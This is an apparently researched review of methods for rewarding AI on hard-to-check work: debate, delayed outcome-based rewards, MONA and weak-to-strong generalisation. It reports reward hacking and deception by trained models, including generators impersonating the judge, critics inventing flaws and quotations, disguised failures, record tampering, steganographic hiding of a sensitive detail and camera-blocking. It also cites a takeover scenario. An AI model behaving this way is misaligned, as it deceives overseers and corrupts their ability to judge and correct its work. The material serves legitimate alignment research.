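With no critic, the generator started inserting comments in which it pretended to be the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions contained these comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also used authoritative language and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

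Such tricks may spread quickly because they work on almost any problem, while each mathematical skill applies to fewer. With only a fifth of the training problems, the policy trained on checked answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had practised. The gap in reward was smaller for the policy trained with the judge alone, which suggests that learning to convince a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics.

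Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, and the policy learned to exploit the judge even faster than in the baseline. In the other, the generator had to write short numbered steps, which might be expected to make checking easier, but its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The researchers suspect that following the format left the generator less effort for the mathematics.

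The researchers don't know exactly why debate worked better. One likely reason is that the critic trained alongside the generator, so when a trick began to succeed, training also rewarded the critic for countering it. In preliminary runs where the critic wasn't trained, the results were no better than with the judge alone. The policy also took longer to reach its peak with debate, because the researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable and only half of each batch trained the generator's solutions.

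This version of debate is also much simpler than the games in the previous section, because the players never divide a claim into smaller ones. So the result is evidence that an opponent helps in training, but it doesn't test the theorems.

### A weaker judge and instructions to mislead

The researchers also made the judge much weaker by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The policy exploited this judge faster. A critique slowed the exploitation, and adding a rebuttal from the generator slowed it further. With both, the policy's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy under debate with the normal judge. In preliminary runs with the normal judge, a rebuttal had made no difference.

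With the weaker judge, the critic regularly invented quotations or falsely claimed that the generator had misread the problem. The generator used bold type, capitals and accusations in its rebuttals. Adding the rebuttal still made the judge more accurate, so a judge can reach a better verdict with two players than with one, even when both argue badly.

In another test, the researchers told the generator to give wrong answers. At first it did, and it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to be wrong. During training it learned to ignore the instruction, and its peak accuracy was close to that of a policy given normal instructions. When the researchers told both players to mislead the weaker judge, the generator again learned to solve the problems, but the critic kept inventing errors and the judge became less reliable.

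This is a mild test, as the researchers say. An instruction to give wrong answers conflicts with the reward from the first step of training, and the policy overcame the instruction even without a critic. A model with a lasting goal of its own might behave differently. The commentary that accompanies *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* notes that debate gives an accurate signal only if both players try to win, and that two copies of an already misaligned model could easily cooperate to fool the judge. The researchers hope that if they start with models that don't yet cooperate this way, training can keep the models from learning to.

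### Why the critic needed a word limit

In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques. The judge favoured long critiques, so the critic soon won on almost every problem. The generator's accuracy collapsed, because a generator that loses whatever it writes gets no more reward for a correct solution than for an incorrect one.

Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. Part of the critic's advantage comes from speaking second, because it can adapt its critique to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will withstand any critique.

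The critic also stopped following its instructions. In most runs, these were to be an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training but rarely did by the end, since its reward was higher whenever the judge rejected the solution. Critics told to attack the solution ended up behaving the same way. Some of the critics' objections were valid, such as pointing out steps the generator had skipped, while others were quibbles about the problem's wording.

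The commentary compares the ideal critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the truth. On this view, the critic may even lie, as long as the generator's first answer becomes more accurate. This makes sense if the judge can usually detect the lies. When the judge can't, false objections lower the reward for good work, as a stricter grader does in the earlier model.

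A word limit makes it harder to overwhelm the judge, but it can prevent the critic from explaining a real flaw. A critic could report a missing run in twenty words, but 150 may be too few to show that ten studies all rest on one doubtful assumption, because the critic would have to say what the assumption is, why it is doubtful and how much the conclusion depends on it.

A further experiment suggests that persuading the judge was harder than finding the error. The researchers trained a critic using the correct answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones fairly well when its reward depended on its own verdict about each solution, but it improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. Saunders and colleagues had found a similar gap between detecting flaws and explaining them. The judge in this experiment may also have been too erratic,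 or too unlikely to change its verdict.

### Two experiments with less helpful critics

Wells and colleagues (2026) trained debaters on mathematics at about the same time. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, their generator's answers became more accurate, but their critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections, and did so more as training went on. Before training, the main model, Qwen3-30B, could already solve most of the problems, and the judge could already tell most right answers from wrong ones. Kenton's team thinks this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton's team used harder problems and a more capable model, so both players had more to learn about the mathematics itself.

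The two results partly agree, since both teams found that the generator can improve while the critic argues dishonestly. Kenton's critic also exploited the judge when it could write as much as it liked, and with the weaker judge it bluffed even under a word limit. The results differ mainly in whether the judge remained reliable. Nobody has run both set-ups with the same models, problems and limits to find out which difference between them matters.

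Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026) at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, used a cheaper stand-in for training. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 outputs in all. Let J(a, c) be the judge's estimate that solution a is right after reading critique c. In the ideal version of the game without rebuttals, the generator picks the solution that holds up best against its strongest critique:

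choose a to maximise the minimum of J(a, c) over all critiques c

The researchers could strengthen one player without changing the other by letting it choose from more solutions or critiques. They tested programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. When the generator picked the solution the judge rated highest, its choices sometimes became less accurate. Adding a critic generally corrected this. But letting the critic choose the best of ten critiques, instead of using an ordinary one, made essentially no difference to accuracy.

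| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Gould and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | Selecting from many outputs |
| Tasks | Hard mathematics | Easier mathematics | Programs, puzzles, formal proofs |
| Generator's accuracy | Higher peak, then level | Rose | Usually rose when a critic was added |
| Strengthening the critic | Judge stayed reliable under a word limit | Judge became less reliable | Little effect |

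The evidence is mixed on whether the critic needs training at all. Gould and colleagues found an ordinary critic about as useful as an optimised one, while Kenton's preliminary runs with fixed critics brought no improvement over the judge alone. The number of attempts may explain the difference. Picking the best of 20 solutions to one question gives the generator little chance to find what a fixed critic always misses. In reinforcement learning, the generator can find such a weakness on one problem and exploit it on thousands of others.

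Gould and colleagues call their result inconclusive. The main analysis covered only 28 questions, and some may have been too easy for a better critic to make a difference. To save money, they switched off the debaters' hidden reasoning. As a result, the critic sometimes listed several false flaws before it found the real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it. On formal proofs, giving the generator more time to think worked better than debate.

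In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models on long-context reasoning problems with checkable answers, using the prover-estimator game from the previous section. They report misaligned incentives even though they designed the rewards to match the theory's assumptions.

### People as judges

Two studies from October 2026 tested debates on people without training the debaters. Carro and colleagues used ten scientific and technical topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 was assigned a true statement to defend and another a false one, and each had three turns of up to 100 words. Participants chose between the two statements before and after reading the debate. The researchers recruited roughly equal numbers of people with right and wrong general beliefs about the topic.

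The five experiments had 507 participants in total, about 92 of them in the main debate experiment, judging by the reported percentages. Accuracy in that experiment rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, which was statistically significant. In the consultancy experiment, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

The gain is real but easy to overstate. After the debate, participants scored only 7.6 points above chance, and 92 people guessing at random would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started 10 points lower than the consultancy group, and people who start below 50% can improve just by becoming less sure and choosing more randomly. The two groups' final results differed by 9 points, which chance alone would produce about one time in four with groups this small.

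Combining the judgements helped more. When the researchers formed groups and gave confident people's votes more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussion after the debate added nothing. Individual participants who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone in the pooled sample. A developer could therefore train only on confident verdicts, but in this sample that would discard nearly three quarters of all verdicts.

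AI judges gave mixed results. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (not a statistically significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The better AI judges probably had most of the facts already, so they had less to gain than the human judges. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, the group's accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%, mostly because panels with a correct majority switched to a wrong answer. Panels of seven judges, drawn from a mix of five models, improved when they discussed the case.

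*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* tested whether style alone can win a debate. Participants read an AI-written debate about who was guilty in a detective story. In some versions, one side used a manipulative style: extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's opinion. Among 369 participants, these styles moved verdicts 8.6 points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. All four styles seemed to help, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any one of them.

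The researchers kept only manipulations that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the 8.6-point figure is for fairly effective manipulations, not typical ones. But these debaters were following written instructions, whereas training could try thousands of styles and keep whichever won most often.

Participants also chose correctly 63% of the time when the side with the right suspect spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Speaking order may not explain this gap, because there were only four stories and the right side always spoke first in the same two, which may have been easier. Participants who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Asking judges to cite such evidence might make them more accurate, but this should be tested, since people who already understood the case may have been more likely to mention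 it.

### What would test debate on fuzzy work?

Kenton and colleagues warn that their result may not carry over from mathematics to tasks without a clear right answer, where a judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one. They suggest training small models on such tasks with a small judge, then measuring the results with a stronger model kept out of training. This would show whether the trained models had learned to fool the small judge in ways the stronger model can detect. It would miss flaws that both judges overlook, much as Gao's experiments could not measure errors in the gold model.

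A better test would have human experts evaluate research reports. Developers could take completed projects, keep the full logs, and train three copies of a model to write up the results. The first copy's reward would come from a judge alone, the second's from a judge with a fixed critic, and the third's from a judge with a critic that is also being trained. The judge would see only the report and any critique, but the experts would also have the logs and would not know which copy wrote which report.

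The experts should grade reports from several stages of training, because debate's main advantage in mathematics appeared after the peak. They should record how often each copy hides a failed run and how often the judge rejects sound work. If the judge's scores rose while the experts' scores fell, debate would have failed the same way ordinary training does. The experts should also read the critiques, because a critic that wins with objections the experts reject is exploiting the judge, even if the reports improve.

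Some of the projects should contain a disputed assumption as well as missing runs. Otherwise the experiment would mostly test whether a critic can tell the judge about a log the judge hasn't seen, and the studies that hid the story from the judge already suggest that critics can do this.

If three experts each spent 45 minutes on every report, as in Goel's study, grading 100 reports from each of the three copies at each of the four stages would take 2,700 hours of expert time.

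## Can rewards wait until the real outcome is known?

A developer could wait to see how work turns out instead of judging whether it looks good. They would grade a forecast once the outcome is known, a research claim once another team has tried to replicate it, and a company strategy by its results. This has worked for forecasts, mainly because developers can use events that are already over. Results for research and strategy are fewer and take much longer to arrive. Late grading also creates an incentive for the model being trained to keep its failures hidden for longer.

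### Training on forecasts

The usual reward for a forecast is the negative Brier score, −(p − y)², where p is the probability the model gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A model maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual estimate. If it estimates that an event is 70% likely, its expected penalty is 0.21 for reporting 70%, 0.25 for reporting 50%, and 0.30 for reporting 100%.

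In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they chose a date before betting closed and showed the model only earlier headlines. In a second round, they added 100,000 questions written by software. They then tested the model on 1,265 newer questions, combining seven of its forecasts for each. The combined forecasts had an average loss of 0.190, compared with 0.202 for OpenAI's much larger o1 and 0.151 for Polymarket's prices. Always answering 50% would give a loss of 0.25.

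The training was unstable. A common algorithm divides each score by the spread of scores on the same question, which shrinks the penalty for a confident mistake. With it, 39% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many of them exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, its forecasts were less extreme, but it sometimes switched between English and Chinese or wrote gibberish, so the researchers added penalties for both. They also used each question only once, because on a second pass the model learned what had happened instead of how to predict it.

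In *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers later trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 5,120 questions generated from news. Its loss on 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus fell from 0.247 to 0.179, while a model seven times its size had a loss of 0.211. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes similar training of the open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general models, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Without research prepared in advance and special forecasting tools, it gained only 3 points.

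In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let the model search the web during training, with three filters to block anything published after the forecast date. The trained model's average loss was 0.254. The researchers emphasise that this beat Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but both models did slightly worse than always answering 50%. The questions were hard because the researchers had left out those on which the market was nearly certain, but the average loss for market prices was still only 0.189. Training mostly improved the model's calibration, meaning how closely its stated probabilities matched how often the events happened.

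None of these projects waited for an outcome. They used past events that took place after the model's training data ended, so the model still had to predict them. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) chose this approach in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* because they considered waiting too slow.

In *FutureWorld*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) waited a day for real outcomes before rewarding forecasts. Each evening, three small models forecast 500 events due by the next day, such as the highest temperature in Dallas. The system stored the attempts, looked up the results the following evening, and then updated the models. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days of training. The system discarded about 36% of questions because they had no result when it checked.

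### Truth or popularity?

A reward based on the real outcome measures whether a forecast was right, as long as someone records the outcome correctly. In *Future-as-Label*, a separate language model read later news to decide each outcome. It never saw the forecasts, so the policy couldn't influence its decisions through them. But the policy could still learn to exploit its consistent errors. For example, if the separate model always counted an announced merger as a completed one, the policy would earn more reward by predicting announcements rather than completions.

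*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) uses the current market price as the correct answer. This avoids waiting for the outcome, but it rewards agreement with the market even when the market is wrong.

A policy may copy other people's predictions even when the reward depends on the real outcome. When Afifi and colleagues let models see the market price, all the models' predictions moved towards it and none reliably beat it, so the researchers hid the price during training. Han and colleagues did not block betting sites, so some of their models' improvement may come from finding the odds. A policy trained on replication results might learn to repeat what researchers in the field already believe, because those beliefs are usually right.

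A model trained on outcomes can nevertheless learn something the crowd has missed. Turtel and colleagues simulated one-share bets with their 2025 model, which made a $52 profit on $433 wagered. Nearly all the profit came from questions on which the market's probability was between 40% and 60%.

Developers have used citations as the delayed outcome for research ideas. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a judge that learned to predict, from titles and abstracts alone, which of two papers had more citations relative to comparable work. That judge then supplied the reward for a model that proposes ideas. In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) use a similar method and call citations a "noisy but scalable proxy" for how widely researchers take up an idea.

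Citations measure popularity. Researchers cite papers that are useful or true, but also papers that are fashionable or that make a mistake others want to correct. Physicists who believed in the aether would have cited work on it. The new ideas don't receive real citations during training, so the reward is a model's prediction of how popular an idea would be. A policy can exploit errors in that prediction, as it can with any other reward model.

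| Source | What the reward measures | How long training waited |
|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | Whether the event happened | No wait, events already over |
| Turtel and colleagues, 2026 | Whether it happened, according to a model reading later news | No wait, events already over |
| Thinking Machines | Whether the event happened | No wait, events already over |
| Afifi and colleagues | Whether the event happened | No wait, events already over |
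| Chandak and colleagues | Whether the answer matches a later news report | No wait, events already over |
| Han and colleagues | Whether the event happened | One day |
| *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* | What bettors believe | No wait |
| *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* and Kale and colleagues | Predicted popularity with other researchers | No wait, a model predicts it |

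### Using research that is already finished

Developers can use the same shortcut for research. They take a project that finished after the model's training cutoff, give the model the question and the evidence available at the start, and compare its conclusion with what the researchers found. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from partway through a finished project, then comparing how well the agent and people continue it. Older models are useful for this because more research has appeared since their training.

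However, the supply of usable projects shrinks as each new model is trained on more of the literature. Chandak and colleagues note that any fixed set of forecasting questions loses value for the same reason. Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that a model's training data may already include the outcomes of resolved questions.

Answers can also leak into the questions. In Chandak's project, a language model wrote questions from news articles, and more than 40% of the selected questions contained the answer. Training on questions that did made the forecaster worse, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer instead of predicting it. The researchers also avoided search engines, since web pages change after publication and the order of results can reflect later events. Research results may leak more easily than news, because scientists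 often discuss them in talks and drafts long before publishing.

A finished project also has results only for the experiments people ran. If the policy proposes a better experiment, the record contains no result for it, and a grader that compares the proposal with the original may mark it down for being different. The published conclusion may be wrong. Someone also still has to judge whether two long reports reach the same conclusion. Chandak and colleagues left out long forecasts because they did not know how to grade them.

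### What waiting costs

When no finished project is available, training has to wait for results. Afifi and colleagues updated their model only 33 times. If each update had to wait six months for results from the current version, training would take more than 16 years. A developer could run a thousand projects at once to get more results for each update, but each update would still have to wait six months.

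By the time a result arrives, the policy has probably changed. An algorithm can correct for this by weighting an old attempt according to how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the old one was. These weights quickly become extreme as attempts get longer. If the current policy is 1% more likely than the old one to produce each of 1,000 tokens, the whole attempt gets a weight of about 21,000.

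Outcomes also depend on luck. If an event is 60% likely, and one forecaster gives it 60% while another gives it 70%, the worse forecast scores better whenever the event happens, which is 60% of the time. Over many questions, the better forecast scores better by an average of 0.01 per question, but it takes nearly 400 independent questions for that difference to reach twice the typical error from chance. Polymarket can supply that many questions, but few research fields produce 400 comparable replications.

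A reward that makes it safe to express uncertainty can also discourage effort. Chandak and colleagues asked a model open questions, such as who would become prime minister of Ukraine. When they trained it only with a version of the Brier score, it answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence about 40% of the time, because a correct but hesitant guess earned very little. Adding a reward for correct answers cut this to about 4%. The earlier pass-rate model had a similar problem when the reward for admitting failure was too high.

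Long projects also make it hard to assign credit. If a strategy fails after 200 decisions, the result doesn't show which decisions were bad. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that for some problems, learning from the final outcome alone takes exponentially more attempts than learning from feedback at each step. Suppose a project succeeds only if 20 yes-or-no decisions are all correct. With feedback on each decision, two attempts are enough to find the right combination. With only the final result, it could take 2²⁰ attempts, about a million. This is an extreme case, because real projects usually provide some feedback along the way.

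Some results never arrive. *FutureWorld* could discard unresolved questions because it had plenty of others, but whether a result arrives may depend on what it is. If scientists publish successful replications sooner than failed ones, a system that discards late results will overrate the original claims.

Other outcomes must never happen, so training can't wait for them. A railway can't find out whether its brakes are safe by carrying passengers until a train crashes. It can use a test track, but then somebody has to judge how closely the tests resemble normal service. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about judging whether an advanced AI system is safe to release, where the outcome that proves the judgment wrong could be a catastrophe.

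### How likely must discovery be?

A developer could give the reward immediately and correct it later if an audit finds a disguised failure. In the earlier model, the grader passes 60% of disguised failures and 10% of admitted ones, and a pass earns 1. Suppose later discovery replaces that 1 with a penalty of −F, and let q be the chance of discovery after a disguised failure has passed. Disguising a failure then earns an average of

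0.6 × [1 − q(1 + F)]

Admitting it earns 0.1. Disguise therefore stops paying when

q > (0.6 − 0.1) / [0.6 × (1 + F)] ≈ 0.83 / (1 + F)

The chance of discovery must be above about 42% when F = 1, but only above about 8% when F = 9. Heavy penalties look attractive because they reduce the number of audits needed.

However, an honest policy also makes mistakes it doesn't notice, and an audit may be unable to tell these from deliberate disguises. Suppose a report that claims success passes 90% of the time, and let m be the chance that an audit later finds a mistake in a report that passed. An honest claim of success then earns an average reward of 0.9 × [1 − m(1 + F)]. This is more than the reward for reporting a failure only if m is below about 44% when F = 1, or below about 9% when F = 9.

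A policy facing the heavier penalty would do better to report a promising but uncertain discovery as a failure, or to choose easier projects. Developers could instead punish concealment and forgive mistakes, but the auditor would then have to establish what the policy knew. A deleted log would be good evidence of concealment, unlike a doubtful assumption that nobody questioned.

Frequent audits also aren't enough if they rarely expose a disguise. The chance of discovery, q, is the share of reports audited multiplied by the chance that an audit exposes the disguise. If audits expose 30% of disguises, auditing every report gives q = 30%, and with F = 1 disguise still raises the expected reward. If audits expose 90%, auditing only half of the reports gives q = 45%, which is enough to remove that advantage.

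Training also changes what audits find, because it reinforces the disguises that keep their reward. If this cuts the share of disguises that audits expose to 5%, auditing every report isn't enough, even with a penalty of F = 9. The penalty would have to be about 16, and an honest policy would then gain by claiming success only if the chance of a mistake being discovered later was below about 5%.

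### Learning to hide failures for longer

So far, the calculation assumes that the policy can't affect whether its gaming is discovered. On a long project, the policy may be able to make discovery less likely by deleting records, choosing methods that are expensive to repeat, or recommending a strategy whose drawbacks appear only after the final review.

Suppose people have a 5% chance of discovering an ordinary disguise each month. Over a year, that adds up to 46%. If the policy can cut the monthly chance to 1% by tampering with the records, the yearly chance falls to 11%. With F = 1, the average rewards are:

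| What the policy does with a failure | Reward without later checks | Reward with a year of checks |
|---|---|---|
| Admits it | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Disguises it | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Disguises it and tampers with the records | 0.60 | 0.46 |

Without later checks, the policy gains nothing by tampering, because it has already received its reward. A year of checks makes ordinary disguise less rewarding than honesty but gives the policy a large incentive to tamper. Developers can reduce this incentive by keeping the records where the policy can't change them, but the policy can still choose a method that nobody will repeat.

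In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt warns that models could learn "long-lasting tampering to game longer-run retrospectively determined rewards". He thinks companies will probably train on real use of their products, partly to fix the overselling he describes. The reward could then depend on whether anyone notices a cheat. Today's blatant cheating rarely survives even a brief check, but he thinks later models might learn tricks that fool people for longer and under closer inspection. He cites Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*, which describes models that learn to pursue measured quality instead of real quality and eventually take over.

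The slow pace of delayed rewards offers some protection, because a policy trained on only a few hundred results is unlikely to learn an elaborate cover-up by trial and error. A more capable model might not need trial and error, though, if it can predict when the review will happen and what the reviewers will look for.

The forecasting experiments can't show how serious this danger is, because their models could search for information but couldn't change the temperature in Dallas or the thermometer that recorded it. A research agent produces much of the evidence that people later use to judge it, so success in forecasting is only weak support for training research agents the same way.

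### Rewarding each step for its foreseen merit

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave nearly the opposite advice in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The policy trains as if each step were its last, while the overseer looks ahead and judges whether the step is a good idea.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step t gets credit for its own reward and for later ones:

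rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where γ, usually slightly below 1, reduces the weight of distant rewards. Under MONA, the action gets credit only for

rₜ + Aₜ

where Aₜ is the overseer's approval of that action, given without seeing how things turned out. If a policy deletes a log at step 3 and its report passes at step 10, ordinary training reinforces the deletion. MONA reinforces it only if the overseer thinks deleting the log was a good idea at the time.

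The researchers tested this in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests that a wrong program could pass. With MONA, a judge rated the quality of the tests themselves, so the model gained nothing by making them easy.

In the second setting, a model had to pass on information about a loan applicant without revealing a sensitive detail, and a later step made a decision based on that information. The rewards came from biased decisions, which the sensitive detail helped predict. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the detail in what it passed on, and MONA prevented this.

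The third was a simple grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole in view of a camera. The designers wanted only one box in the hole. The ordinary agent learned to block the camera with a box and then push in more, while the MONA agent did the intended task.

MONA gives up some performance in return. The ordinary agents often earned more of the measured reward, and they got the extra by cheating. But MONA also blocks good plans whose value the overseer doesn't foresee. Suppose an odd-looking preliminary experiment would raise a project's chance of success from 40% to 70%. Ordinary training could discover this from the results. A MONA policy would learn to run the experiment only if the overseer saw its value in advance, so the policy's plans can't improve far beyond what the overseer can appreciate.

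MONA also doesn't stop cheating within a single step. If the overseer approves a final report that leaves out four failed runs, training will reinforce the omission. On fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, the overseer may be as bad at predicting which steps will help as it is at judging finished work. However, it may be easier to recognise that deleting a log is suspicious than to find out what the log contained.

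Developers could combine the two approaches by using delayed outcomes to test overseers rather than to reward policies. They could ask several overseers which research plans will replicate, wait for the results, and let the most accurate overseer give approval under MONA. The policy would then get no direct reward for keeping a failure hidden until the review is over. But if developers kept replacing overseers based on those results, they would favour overseers that approve whatever leads to good-looking results later, including successful cover-ups.

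## Does honest work learned on checkable tasks carry over to uncheckable ones?

Skills learned on tasks with checkable answers often carry over to other tasks, though less well the more the tasks differ. It is less clear whether honesty carries over. Cheating can, since models that learned to cheat on programming tests have also misbehaved in situations unrelated to programming.

The remedies so far try to grade difficult work more accurately. Developers could instead train a model on tasks they can already grade and rely on it to work the same way on other tasks. If this succeeded, nobody would need to grade disputed research during training, and the model would have no flawed grader to exploit.

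### True tasks and training proxies

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish the *true task*, which is the work developers want done, from the *training proxy*, which is the easier work they train a model on instead. In their example, the true task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is behaving honestly, and the proxy is to predict the results of existing honesty evaluations. A program can score these predictions. A model that predicts well may have learned what drives models' behaviour, which should help it design experiments too.

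However, the proxy is only as good as those evaluations. If they test only whether models admit failures when asked, a model could predict the results perfectly and still learn nothing about failures that models leave out of their reports.

A proxy can also teach a skill without teaching honesty. With a perfect checker, the earlier pass-rate model has t = 1 and f = g = 0, so a policy that succeeds 40% of the time earns 0.40 whether it admits its failures or disguises them. The checker removes the reward for disguise but doesn't reward honesty. A developer could give admitted failures a reward of 0.1, which raises the honest policy's average to 0.46. But training wouldn't favor that policy over one that admits failures only when a program could expose them, which also earns 0.46 because the two behave differently only on work that nobody can check.

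### A weak teacher and a stronger student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a related problem at OpenAI: what a model learns from a teacher that is worse at the task than the model could be. Small models played the part of human overseers, and large ones played the part of future systems that people can't fully judge. For each task, the researchers took three steps:

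1. They trained a small model on correct answers. This was the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labelled new examples, making some mistakes, and a large model trained on those labels. This was the student.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do. This was the ceiling.

They then calculated the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

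If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor scores 0, and one that matches the ceiling model scores 1. Later work, including *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), uses the same procedure, and AI agents have since done research to raise the PGR.

A student model can outperform its teacher because it already learned a lot from predicting text. A model that can write complicated code can probably tell, to some extent, whether the code does what the user asked. The teacher's labels then only have to indicate which part of the model's knowledge to use.

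The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computation in its initial training as the smallest.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | Improvement with other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between models |
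| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some narrow gaps | Higher when models of intermediate size passed on the labels |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | 10 to 20 points higher after extra training on the text of the answers |

Predicting preferences is the closest of these tasks to grading open-ended work, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues also didn't train a policy against the resulting reward models, so their experiments don't show whether such a model would withstand the kind of optimisation that lowered true quality in Gao's experiments.

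The main danger is that the student learns to predict what its supervisor would say instead of what is true. Ordinary training on the supervisor's labels rewards this, and with unlimited data it should produce a perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. The students did copy some mistakes, and in many cases they agreed with the supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. When the gap between the models was large, a student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the training data. On the language questions, stopping when accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by 15 points, but the researchers needed the correct answers to find the peak.

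The method that raised the PGR to nearly 80% rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. This made the student copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. Larger students also copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, even without this method.

Burns and colleagues warn that language models may copy human mistakes more easily than the mistakes of small models. Training on enormous amounts of human writing makes them good at predicting what people will think, and they have had no similar training in predicting small models' errors. A student model trained on the verdicts of nineteenth-century physicists might learn what those physicists would accept about the aether more easily than what was true. The results may also be too optimistic because the models' training text probably included people doing similar tasks well. An ability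 that nobody has demonstrated could be harder to bring out.

### From easy questions to hard ones

The quality of the supervisor is central in later theory. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's errors and concludes that the supervisor has to generalise well and give well-calibrated probabilities, and that the student has to stop training before it fits the supervisor's mistakes. Human supervisors are, by definition, unlikely to meet the first condition on fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

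*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that training without outside labels can match or exceed human supervision on crisp and fuzzy tasks, including the training of a general-purpose assistant. It also cites earlier work in which unsupervised methods often failed to find what a model knew because they picked up other prominent features of the model. Researchers need some way to score the results to show that a method matches human supervision, so this success doesn't settle what would happen on tasks that nobody can score.

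Developers can also train a model on correct answers to easy questions and hope that it learns to answer hard ones. This resembles training on checkable tasks more closely than Burns's experiments do, because the labels are right but the questions are too easy. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested models of several families and sizes on six benchmarks. The researchers sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty with a statistical method from educational testing, then trained and tested models on different levels. Improvements carried over only to a limited extent and shrank significantly as the gap in difficulty grew, whether models trained on easy questions and answered hard ones or the reverse.

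These results are about correct answers and don't cover honest reporting. Solving a harder problem takes more knowledge, but admitting failure may not, so honesty might carry over better than accuracy. But hard tasks also produce more failures, and so more occasions for dishonesty.

### Will broad enough training cover the rest?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is optimistic. He told Dwarkesh Patel in the podcast interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026) that reinforcement learning is repeating the history of text prediction. OpenAI's early model GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of mostly literary text, and its improvements did not carry over well to other kinds of text. Its successor, GPT-2, learned from a broad sample of the internet. It could roughly continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, although it had never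 seen that exact task.

Amodei says that models already generalise substantially from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones. He expects generalisation to increase as reinforcement learning, which began with tasks such as mathematics competitions and then moved on to programming, continues to spread to many other kinds of work. He gave a 90% chance of what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. Apart from events such as wars, his main doubt was about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing method CRISPR, or writing a novel. If he is wrong, he expects models to do all the verifiable tasks but only some of the others.

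*On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a LessWrong commentary, mostly agrees but says models do less well outside the kinds of task they were trained on. It adds that more work is verifiable than one might think, because hard tasks have checkable parts.

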